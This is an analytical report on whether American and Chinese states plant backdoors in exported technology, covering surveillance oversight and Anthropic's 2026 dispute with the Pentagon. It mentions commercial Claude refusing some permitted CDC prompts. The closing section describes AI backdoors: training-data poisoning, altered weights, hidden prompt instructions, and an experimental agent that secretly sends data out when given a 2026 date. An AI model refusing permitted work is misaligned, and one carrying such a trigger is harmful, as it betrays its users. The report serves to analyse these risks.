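The case with the best technical evidence involved tax software. In June 2020 the American security firm Trustwave reported that a client had opened an office in China, where its bank required it to install a program for paying local taxes. The program worked, but two hours after installation it secretly installed a second one, which Trustwave called GoldenSpy. GoldenSpy gave a remote operator full control of the computer and stayed there even if the client uninstalled the tax software. Within days of the report, somebody used the tax software's updater to delete GoldenSpy and its traces. Trustwave could not tell who was behind it or whether anyone had used it to steal data. Still, outsiders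 could examine the code, which they could not do in the better-known cases.

The African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa was a gift from China, built by a Chinese state company. In January 2018 Le Monde reported that, every night from 2012 to 2017, the building's servers had sent data to Shanghai. Technicians noticed that traffic peaked between midnight and 2 am, when the offices were empty. The organisation replaced the servers, and a later search found hidden microphones. China called the story absurd, and the African Union's chairman also denied it.

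The theft probably happened, although Le Monde relied on unnamed sources inside the organisation and nobody has published the network records. The Financial Times soon obtained a similar account from African officials, and the chairman's denial is weak evidence because the organisation depended on Chinese money. Huawei's involvement is unproven. It supplied equipment for the building, but whoever set up the servers could have arranged the transfers without its help. Le Monde also reported that GCHQ had intercepted African Union officials' emails.

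Britain has examined Huawei's products more thoroughly than any other country is known to have. From 2010, a centre near Oxford inspected the company's source code. Huawei paid for the centre and British officials oversaw it. Its 2019 report described careless engineering, including a product that contained 70 full copies of four versions of the OpenSSL library, some old and known to be insecure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, did not believe that the defects came from Chinese state interference.

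That finding deserves weight because the British inspectors had access to Huawei's code and no reason to flatter the company. But they could not confirm that the source code they had read matched the software running in British networks, because Huawei's process for building the software did not give repeatable results. The product's many accidental flaws would also make a deliberate one easier to hide. In July 2020 Britain ordered its carriers to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It said that US sanctions would force Huawei to use unfamiliar chips, and did not cite the discovery of a backdoor.

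In December 2021, Bloomberg reported a more serious allegation, that in 2012 a Huawei software update had infected an Australian telephone network with code that recorded traffic, sent it to China and then deleted itself. Bloomberg cited nearly two dozen former officials who had received briefings about it. Some blamed Chinese spies among Huawei's technicians and did not claim that its management knew. Huawei denied the report, and nobody has published the code. The number of sources makes the report hard to dismiss, but they may all have been repeating the same Australian intelligence.

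Files that Snowden leaked, published in 2014, describe how the NSA broke into Huawei's network to look for links to the Chinese military and to learn how to spy on foreign customers through Huawei's equipment. No published file mentions the agency finding a Chinese backdoor.

Bloomberg's best-known story on the subject is also its weakest. In October 2018 it reported that Chinese military agents had added tiny spy chips to circuit boards made in China for Supermicro, an American server company, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. It cited 17 unnamed sources. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued unusually detailed denials, and American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt the denials from Apple and Amazon. An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested its boards and found nothing. Bloomberg stood by the story and published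 a longer version in 2021, but nobody has produced one of the chips.

The attack described in the Supermicro story is physically possible and similar in principle to the NSA's interception of Cisco parcels. But a photograph and an internal NSA newsletter document the Cisco interceptions. The Supermicro story lacks comparable evidence, so it should not count against Chinese manufacturing.

The closest Chinese equivalent to the Snowden leak came in February 2024, when someone posted more than 500 files from i-Soon, a contractor in Shanghai. The files showed that Chinese police and intelligence agencies paid the company to hack foreign governments. They describe break-ins, not backdoors supplied by Chinese manufacturers, but a small contractor would have had little reason to know about any such backdoors.

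## Oversight, leaks and what they have constrained, 2013 to 2026

The United States has judges, legislators and a privacy board with some power to examine secret surveillance, and a press that can publish what they miss. China has no real equivalent. Defenders of American technology argue that these checks make US compulsion of companies safer than China's, because somebody will restrain the agencies or at least tell the public.

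### Who exposed the American cases

The table gives the time from the start of each operation, as far as it is known, to its first credible exposure. It leaves out proposals that the government itself announced, such as the Clipper chip. The Athens taps, Stuxnet, Flame and fast16 are probably American, but no US government has admitted to them.

| Case | Start and exposure | Years | Who first exposed it | What changed |
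|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA ownership of Crypto AG | 1970, 1995 | 25, or 50 until proof | Journalists, later with leaked histories | Some customers left. A Swiss inquiry followed in 2020. |
| Collection without court orders | 2001, 2005 | 4 | Journalists | Congress authorised a similar programme in 2007 |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | 2003, 2007 | 4, or 10 until the leaks | Outside researchers | NIST withdrew it after the leaks |
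| Athens phone taps | 2004, 2006 | About 2 | Ericsson's engineers, after a fault | Greece fined Vodafone and sought a CIA officer's arrest |
| fast16 | 2005, 2026 | 21 | Outside researchers | Nothing known |
| Bulk telephone records | 2006, 2013 | 7 | Snowden | Congress ended the programme in 2015 |
| PRISM | 2007, 2013 | 6 | Snowden | A European court struck down two data agreements |
| Stuxnet | About 2007, 2010 | 3 | Outside researchers | Verisign revoked two certificates |
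| Dual_EC_DRBG in Juniper's firewalls | 2008, 2015 | 7 | Juniper and outside researchers | Juniper removed it |
| Flame | By 2010, 2012 | At least 2 | Outside researchers | Microsoft repaired its update system |
| Cisco parcels | By 2010, 2014 | At least 4 | Snowden | Cisco disguised some shipments |
| EternalBlue | By 2012, 2017 | At least 5 | The Shadow Brokers | Microsoft patched the flaw |
| Google's and Yahoo's private links | Unknown, 2013 | Unknown | Snowden | The companies encrypted them |
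| Lavabit's keys | 2013, 2013 | Under 1 | The owner, then a court | The company closed |
| Yahoo's mail scanner | 2015, 2016 | 1 | Former employees, through Reuters | Nothing known |
| Order to Apple | 2016, 2016 | 0 | A court | The FBI found another way in |
| Facebook Messenger calls | 2018, 2018 | Under 1 | Reuters | Facebook won under seal |
| ANOM | 2018, 2021 | 3 | The police | The operation ended |

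The median delay, excluding the private links, is four years. The real delay is probably longer, because nobody can count the operations that are still secret.

Courts made public the order to Apple and unsealed the Lavabit papers, but both cases were criminal investigations. No court, inspector general, congressional committee or privacy board was the first to expose any of the intelligence operations. The closest any of them came was in 2009, when a court released a censored ruling on Yahoo's challenge that did not name the company.

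Some overseers knew about the programmes but could not lawfully describe them. In 2012 the government let Senator Ron Wyden say that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) had found some surveillance unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment. The government fought a lawsuit seeking the court's opinion and released it only in August 2013, after Snowden's leaks. Secrecy also kept challengers out of the ordinary courts. As The Nation's *How the Government Misled the Supreme Court on Warrantless Wiretapping* recounts, the magazine and other organisations challenged the 2008 surveillance law, but the Supreme Court turned them away early in 2013 because they could not prove that the government had collected their messages. In Britain, too, a newspaper reported Apple's notice first, and the tribunal confirmed it 21 months later.

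Companies and standards bodies made most of the repairs. Congress took a power away from the agencies in only one of the 18 cases, the programme that collected Americans' telephone records.

### What formal oversight has achieved

The USA Freedom Act of 2015 made that change. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had found the telephone programme illegal in 2014, according to PolicyRisk. The Act also let the FISC hear from outside lawyers, required the government to publish the court's significant opinions as far as secrecy allows, and let companies publish rough totals of the orders they receive.

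The published opinions have revealed serious violations. The Brennan Center's *How the FBI Violated the Privacy Rights of Tens of Thousands* (2019) describes an opinion in which the court held that the FBI's procedures for searching Section 702 data for information about Americans broke both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The government released the opinion that October, and no leaker was involved. Formal oversight therefore has a better record of finding broken rules in programmes the public already knows about than of revealing unknown ones.

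Oversight has occasionally helped foreigners as well. In 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, after the FISC had delayed its yearly approval over improper searches for information about Americans. The change also protected people abroad who were not targets but had mentioned one, although the dispute was about Americans' rights.

Company transparency reports are less useful. A company may choose to report the number of customers affected by intelligence orders in bands such as 0 to 499, so a company with no affected customers publishes the same range as one with 499. When a company receives its first order for a kind of product, it must leave that order out of its reports for 540 days. The reports can show that a large provider receives many demands, but customers of a new service can't use them to rule out an order.

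### What the figure of 278,000 counts

An April 2022 opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which the government published in May 2023, describes the best-known violation. Fox News reported the violation as more than 278,000 improper searches for US citizens. The opinion, as quoted in Lawfare's *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*, refers to "non-compliant" searches of "raw FISA-acquired information", which could include data from individual court orders as well as from Section 702. The court's *FISC Order In Response to Querying Violations* (2023) confirms that the FBI applied practically the same standard to searches of both.

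The figure also counts searches, not people or messages read. Anchorage Daily News (2023) reports that one analyst ran a batch search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and that another set of improper searches gave nobody access to raw Section 702 messages. The Record says the figure covers 2020 and early 2021, while Fox says it covers the year ending in November 2021. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the government found the violations when it reviewed the FBI's searches, so internal checks worked, but only after the FBI had run the searches.

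The FBI has since reported far fewer searches for Americans.

| Year | Reported FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Every such search now needs prior approval and is audited twice afterwards. PCLOB staff reported that 98.5 percent of the searches made between April and November 2024 followed the rules, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) cites their findings as good news about the reforms.

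These figures leave out searches made with a filter in one FBI system. An agent looking at a foreign target's messages could choose a name from a list of people who had written to that target and see only that person's messages. The FBI did not record this as a search. Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter in about August 2024, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit*. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, pointed out in testimony to Congress that nobody can now say how many such searches there were or how many broke the rules. Glenn Gerstell, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, told CyberScoop that most would probably have complied, but acknowledged that the data to check this doesn't exist. The reported decline began before the 2024 reforms and is probably real, though smaller than the table suggests.

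### The unpublished ruling of March 2026

On March 17, 2026, the FISC reportedly found the problem again. According to the Brennan Center's summary of newspaper reports, the FBI had kept using a similar filter after the Justice Department shut down the first, and the NSA and CIA had such tools too. The court still approved another year of collection, so surveillance continues even though Section 702 lapsed in June. CyberScoop reported that the administration planned to appeal against the court's view of the filters.

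The public still cannot read the ruling. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, one from each party, asked the administration to publish it by May 15. *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, says the administration ignored the request. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the statutory deadline passed in September. EPIC sued for the ruling on November 24. A year earlier, ODNI (2025) had published the court's previous yearly opinion after 178 days.

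Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that the administration is breaking the law to hide misconduct. The missed deadline is documented, but the motive is his inference. The government took even longer to release some earlier rulings, including 13 months for the one from April 2022. The latest delay did more damage because Congress was deciding whether to renew the surveillance law. Wyden (2026) had to describe the court's findings to other senators in a classified letter, which they and their cleared staff could read only in a secure office.

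Wyden has also warned of a separate secret interpretation of Section 702, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026). He told the Senate that several administrations had relied on it (Congressional Record, 2026). He knows what the interpretation is but cannot tell the public, much as in the years before Snowden's leaks.

### A privacy board with one member

The privacy board can read classified files and publish its own conclusions, so it is well placed to tell outsiders how a programme works. It has five seats and needs three members to conduct official oversight business. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* recounts that a White House official emailed Democratic members on January 21, 2025, and gave them two days to resign. President Trump removed three Democrats, leaving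 Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member. One of the three was Edward Felten, the computer scientist who had reviewed Dual_EC_DRBG for NIST's advisers.

Felten and Travis LeBlanc sued. A judge ordered their reinstatement in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended the order in July because it thought the president could probably dismiss them. It then waited for the Supreme Court's decision on the Federal Trade Commission, which went in the president's favour in June 2026. In November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging the appeals court to protect the board, which suggests that the court had not yet ruled. Late that month, PCLOB's *Events and Press* named only one member, Williams.

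The board's staff published their April 2026 report on Section 702 without a vote. The report's figures on searches match the agencies' published ones, and the staff have since criticised the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats as lacking rigour. An ACLU lawyer cited in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) therefore goes too far in calling the report the work of one member hostile to civil liberties and saying nobody should take it seriously. But the board had no Democrat to dissent from the conclusions, whereas three of the five members had written separate statements on its 2023 report.

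The board had also lost its quorum by early 2017 because nobody had filled its vacancies, according to The Intercept (2017). New appointments could fix a missing quorum, but they would not restore the board's independence now if the president can dismiss any member whose findings he dislikes.

### What protects a foreigner

Most of these safeguards protect Americans. Foreigners depend mainly on Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022. It requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, and forbids spying to suppress dissent or give American companies a commercial advantage. It also applies to interception abroad.

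Under the order, a German who suspects that the NSA has read her email can complain to her data protection authority, which passes the complaint to a civil liberties officer at ODNI. If she is dissatisfied with the result, she can ask the Data Protection Review Court to look again. The attorney general appoints its judges from outside the government. A lawyer with a security clearance argues for her interests but cannot tell her what the files contain. The court's decision binds the agencies, and it can order them to delete her data. Whatever the outcome, she receives the same standard reply, which says that the review either found no violation or led to a remedy. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from these replies whether the court ever rules against the agencies.

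An official at Indonesia's energy ministry could use this process only if the US attorney general approved her country. The order's general limits cover her, but she has no way to enforce them.

The president can revoke the order without asking Congress. The attorney general can remove a country from the approved list, or abolish the court by withdrawing the regulation that set it up. The president can also add new purposes for surveillance, and keep them secret if he decides that publishing them would endanger national security.

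Trump has kept the order. In July 2026 Williams met the EU's justice commissioner to discuss the privacy board's role in it. Revoking the order would probably end the Data Privacy Framework. That commercial threat protects Europeans better than the order's text does, and Indonesia has much less leverage of this kind.

### Why known cases cannot rank the two states

The long list of American cases does not prove that Washington plants more backdoors than Beijing, because the number of known cases also depends on how often backdoors are discovered. The expected number is the number of backdoors a state has obtained multiplied by the probability that each becomes public. Suppose both states obtained 40. If outsiders discover 45 percent of the American ones and 5 percent of the Chinese ones, they will know of 18 American cases and 2 Chinese cases. Two known Chinese cases could also result from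 10 backdoors with a discovery rate of 20 percent, or from 200 with a rate of 1 percent.

An American backdoor is almost certainly more likely to become public than a Chinese one. US courts publish some files, former US officials talk to reporters, and one contractor gave journalists many thousands of documents. China punishes such disclosures more severely, and its press could not publish them. But Western governments and security companies have searched Chinese products hard and have strong reasons to announce a discovery. They have not published proof of a backdoor planted on Beijing's orders, which is some evidence that such backdoors are uncommon in widely exported products, or at least well hidden.

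A fairer comparison would have the same inspectors search a random sample of products from both countries, with access to the source code and a way to confirm that it matches the product sold. Britain did much of this for Huawei, but nobody has published an equivalent inspection of a large American supplier.

Researchers could also measure how often independent routes of discovery, such as leaks and technical research, reveal the same cases. Engineers or outside researchers first exposed six of the cases in the table, and leaked NSA files contained evidence about at least three of the six. The files on Dual_EC_DRBG and the Athens taps came out after the first exposure, while those on fast16 came out in 2017, nine years before its first exposure. If leaks cover roughly half of the operations researchers find, they may also miss roughly half of those researchers never find. This is a crude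 estimate from six cases, and operations that evade researchers may also leave fewer documents to leak. Even a crude estimate is impossible for China, because the i-Soon files concern a hacking contractor rather than manufacturers.

Opened archives, as with Crypto AG, would be better evidence than either method, but they may become available decades too late to help a buyer. For now, the two states' legal powers are easier to compare than their conduct, although even the American statutes are an incomplete guide to those powers because some interpretations of them are secret.

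### Deterrent or late discovery

The favourable reading is that openness deters abuse because American officials have to expect exposure. The FBI's searches for Americans fell after pressure from the court and Congress. Former officials say the NSA must now weigh the consequences before it seeks a backdoor in a commercial product. A Chinese agency has less reason to fear the press or a hostile committee.

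On the sceptical reading, Americans only find out afterwards. By the time of exposure, the agencies had usually collected intelligence for years, and nobody made them give it up. The filter problem apparently returned within two years of its discovery. The NSA could not find its report on the lessons of Dual_EC_DRBG when Wyden's office asked for it. Exposure often depended on people who broke the law, such as Snowden.

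The deterrent seems to work where the victims are American voters and the rules are public enough for a court to check. It is weak for foreigners, since surveillance of them grew after 2013 under a law that Congress renewed twice. Foreigners benefit more from discovery than from deterrence, even when discovery comes late. Once the problems were known, Juniper's customers could install a repaired version, Google could encrypt its cables, and German officials could choose another telephone company. Users of a Chinese product with a similar weakness might wait much longer to learn of it.

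## US AI developers and their government, 2024 to 2026

The best-documented dispute between the US government and an AI developer took place largely in public, over a few weeks in early 2026, whereas most of the American operations described so far stayed secret for years. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Defense Department use them without restrictions, and the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Two lawsuits have since put on record what officials demanded, what they threatened and what the company was technically able to do. American developers have other ties to the state, most of which are better evidence of access than of any particular request.

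### Contracts, a board seat and Army commissions

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI had won a similar one in June. Such a contract gives the Pentagon no right to other customers' data, but it lets the Pentagon ask for a special version of a model or for looser terms, and threaten to take its business elsewhere. The Pentagon asked Anthropic for looser terms and threatened it with much more than the loss of its contract.

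Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the NSA until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. The NSA could use him as an informal channel for requests, much as Beijing could use ByteDance's state-appointed director. But OpenAI chose Nakasone, and did so after he had left the government. He cannot order surveillance, and his appointment does not show that the NSA has asked OpenAI for anything.

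In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise it on adopting new technology. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. An officer must obey lawful orders on duty, but the Army can't use a commission to direct what he does at his company. The commission is more likely to affect his sympathies, and might make it harder for him to refuse a request from people he serves with.

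In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. The institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST, which once deferred to the NSA over Dual_EC_DRBG. Its testers can ask for early access, versions with weaker safeguards, and repairs. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. That testing made users safer, but a government that finds flaws first can also keep some of them secret, as the NSA did with the flaw that EternalBlue exploited.

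The closest tie is classified work, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's in detail. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Claude Gov exists partly because the ordinary models refuse some government tasks. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude rejected some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The government can therefore get a more compliant model without changing the one everyone else uses.

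### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction on use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

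The surveillance ban protected only Americans, and neither ban would stop the Pentagon from using Claude to study the communications of an official at Indonesia's energy ministry. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the department already allowed it to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect certain kinds of intelligence.

On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic's head of policy has given an account of the meeting, which the government has not disputed. In that account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic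 until 5 pm on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require companies to accept its orders and fill them before other customers'. It is unclear whether the government could have used the Act in this way. Regulations under the Act let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that both exceptions applied.

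Much would also depend on whether the government ordered a change to the contract or to the model. Anthropic's two bans were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing on the Pentagon, so dropping them would have required no new software. But if Claude's training made it refuse a task, the government would have to order Anthropic to train a different model, which would be compelled redesign, like the FBI's demand that Apple write new software. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court ruled on it.

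Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave some of them six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not cooperate during that time. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. His lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory authority for this ban. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the designation.

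The government did not behave as though it feared sabotage. Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, wrote a memorandum on March 2 that described Claude as "a black box controlled by a hostile party". But on March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, he emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, news outlets reported that the NSA had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

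### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252, enacted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| What is the risk? | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Someone may sabotage a product, extract its data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
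| Does the law require hostile conduct? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful, September 25, 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's rationale rested entirely on Michael's four-page memorandum. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin pointed out that many defense suppliers could slip an unwanted function into an update. Anthropic differed from them only in having questioned the department and explained its refusal publicly, and she did not accept that this made it a saboteur.

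The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start, declining in April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court gave less weight to financial harm to one company than to the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. In September it upheld the designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute.

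The two courts do disagree about whether the department punished Anthropic for its speech. Lin found direct evidence of retaliation in Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and in the memorandum's complaints about the company's statements to the press. The D.C. Circuit held that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term it considered essential. The timing partly supports the D.C. Circuit, because Hegseth made the designation conditional on the contract term two days before Amodei publicly refused it. But newspapers had already covered the dispute for weeks, and a failed negotiation does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop military suppliers from buying Claude for unrelated work. Anger at Anthropic's public stance probably made the punishment harsher, even if the refusal prompted it.

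### Can a developer "manipulate" its own model?

Anthropic told the appeals court in April that it had no visibility into its models, technical control over them or "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed them, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. Anthropic's head of public sector business gave a more detailed account to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the government offered no evidence against it. According to that account, Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and the model does not change afterwards. Anthropic cannot alter it remotely, switch it off or read the Pentagon's prompts. A safeguard in Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new one, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before the Pentagon decides whether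 to use it.

The government shifted its argument to future versions, saying Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" before delivery. The appeals judges had also told the parties to address whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, according to the law firm Jones Walker. At oral argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

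Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Rao joined it. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, reports that the majority defined "manipulate" as to skilfully arrange, operate or control something, and "deny" as to decline to grant or allow it. The majority reasoned that Anthropic arranges Claude's behaviour by training it, and that it wanted to withhold two uses. Anthropic could do this without a back door, because the military would keep needing newer models and could not use systems that "remain trapped in amber". The company's good intentions made no difference, since the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

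The majority was right that training gives a developer control over a model's behaviour and that testing might not reveal a backdoor. But this is true of every developer, so it doesn't explain why Claude would be riskier than its replacement. The majority found that Anthropic's refusal distinguished it from the others, but a company that openly writes a restriction into a contract lets its customer object or buy elsewhere, while one that secretly changes its model does not.

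Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar distinction in her dissent, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and therefore means deliberate subversion through deception. In her view, Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat.

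Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to the rehearing because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. As of November 20, when Morse wrote, the court had not decided and the designation remained in force.

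### Surveillance directives and hosted models

The Pentagon negotiated over its own use of Claude, but an intelligence agency that wants to know what other people type into a hosted model can use a secret surveillance order instead of negotiating.

Section 702 probably covers companies that run public chatbots. Suppose the Indonesian official uses an American chatbot to draft her ministry's negotiating position on gas exports. The NSA could put the email address she logs in with on its collection list, and the developer would have to hand over her conversations and uploaded files. These could reveal more than her emails, because people often show a chatbot early drafts and doubts they would not send to a colleague. The developer might object that she was not communicating with another person, but that argument looks weak because the statute lets the government acquire foreign intelligence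 information and does not limit it to messages between people.

American authorities already use ordinary legal orders to get chatbot data. Forbes reported in October 2025 on a warrant in which Homeland Security investigators asked OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user. A business customer can reduce this risk with a contract under which the developer stores no conversations and so has no past ones to hand over. But a directive also applies to future messages. Whether it could require the developer to start recording them depends on the meaning of "assistance", which is unsettled.

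A developer that had no directive when Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 could argue that the government can no longer issue one. The government could answer that its yearly authorisation is still in force and lets it add providers until March 2027. Any such dispute may have taken place in secret.

### The export order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, a US export order led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. Customers who relied on either model had to use something else for 18 days, until the government lifted the controls on June 30.

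Foreigners can normally keep machines they bought before an export ban, but a government order can cut existing customers off from a hosted model within hours. In this case Americans lost access to the models too, even though export controls are aimed at foreigners. If a developer cannot reliably tell who and where its users are, switching a model off for everyone may be the fastest way to comply.

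Two months earlier, Anthropic had told the appeals court that it had no kill switch. The statements are consistent because the earlier one was about copies of Claude that the Pentagon ran on its own classified systems. Ordinary customers use a service that Anthropic or its cloud partners can turn off. The commercial version of Claude also has safeguards that monitor use in real time and can sometimes intervene.

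The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would support a foreign government in calling an American AI service a supply chain risk. The American developer shapes the model through training, and the US government can make the developer "decline to grant or allow" access. The majority's test does not require either of them to have a bad motive.

### What Anthropic's refusal achieved

On an optimistic reading, these events show that an American AI company can publicly defy its government and survive. Anthropic published its reasons, sued within a week of receiving the formal notice, won an injunction that month, and kept its two bans. No Chinese developer is known to have done anything similar. Even the D.C. Circuit's ruling only lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain; it does not let the Pentagon make Anthropic retrain the model. Anthropic accepted in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026)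 that the Pentagon may choose its own contractors.

A more pessimistic reading is that the government made refusal so expensive that other companies will avoid refusing. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and the company estimated that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that government actions could hurt revenue and disrupt the business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The Pentagon also found another supplier within hours, so Anthropic's refusal may have affected which company's model the military used more than what the military could do with AI.

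The optimistic reading is stronger for American users, whom the surveillance ban was meant to protect, and for public demands that a company can challenge in court. It is much weaker for foreigners. Anthropic's willingness to fight over a contract is some evidence that it would also resist a secret order to weaken its models, but Yahoo fought a secret order and lost. Although Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's designation in two courts, it complied with the export order in June by switching the models off, so its defiance did not help foreign customers.

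## What the precedents imply for AI models

Anthropic and the US government fought over terms of use and export rules, not anything hidden in Claude, whereas most of the older cases involved hidden weaknesses. To learn from those cases, a buyer has to work out which of the five routes to a backdoor would work on an AI model.

### The five routes applied to AI

A state that secretly owned an AI developer could decide what its model learned, much as the CIA and the BND decided which algorithms Crypto AG sold. But the agencies bought Crypto for about $6 million, while investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Grogan's *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). No chain of intermediaries could hide a purchase of that size. A small firm that adapts an open-weight model and sells it to ministries would be a more practical target. Its customers, like ANOM's, would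 be relying on a product without knowing that a government controlled it.

The nearest AI equivalent to Dual_EC_DRBG is a popular open-weight model that other companies build into their products, because a weakness in the model could affect all of those products. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Companies can drop a model more easily than a standard because no certification rule requires them to use it, but they are less likely to know that they should. Shumow and Ferguson identified the danger in Dual_EC_DRBG from its published formulas, whereas nobody can determine a model's behaviour from its weights in that way.

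The precedents for compelled access apply almost unchanged to hosted models, because a government can order the developer to hand over users' prompts. They don't apply to weights that users have downloaded and run on their own machines, since the developer then has no prompts to hand over.

Compelled redesign would be easier with a hosted model than it was with the iPhone, because the operator can add hidden instructions to one customer's prompts without touching their equipment. If the customer has downloaded the weights, the developer can change only later versions, which the customer can decline to install.

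An outsider can still plant a weakness without the developer's consent by poisoning the training text or by breaking in and altering the weights before release. Checking that a downloaded file matches the published one would not reveal either attack, just as it would not have helped Juniper's customers.

The damage a downloaded model can do depends on what its owner allows it to do. On a disconnected computer, a model that only answers questions can mislead its user but can't send anything out. A model that writes code can leave flaws for somebody to exploit later. An agent, which uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself, may be able to open files and connect to the internet. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an experimental open-weight agent that behaved normally unless its instructions gave a date in 2026, in which case it added a step that sent data to an outsider.

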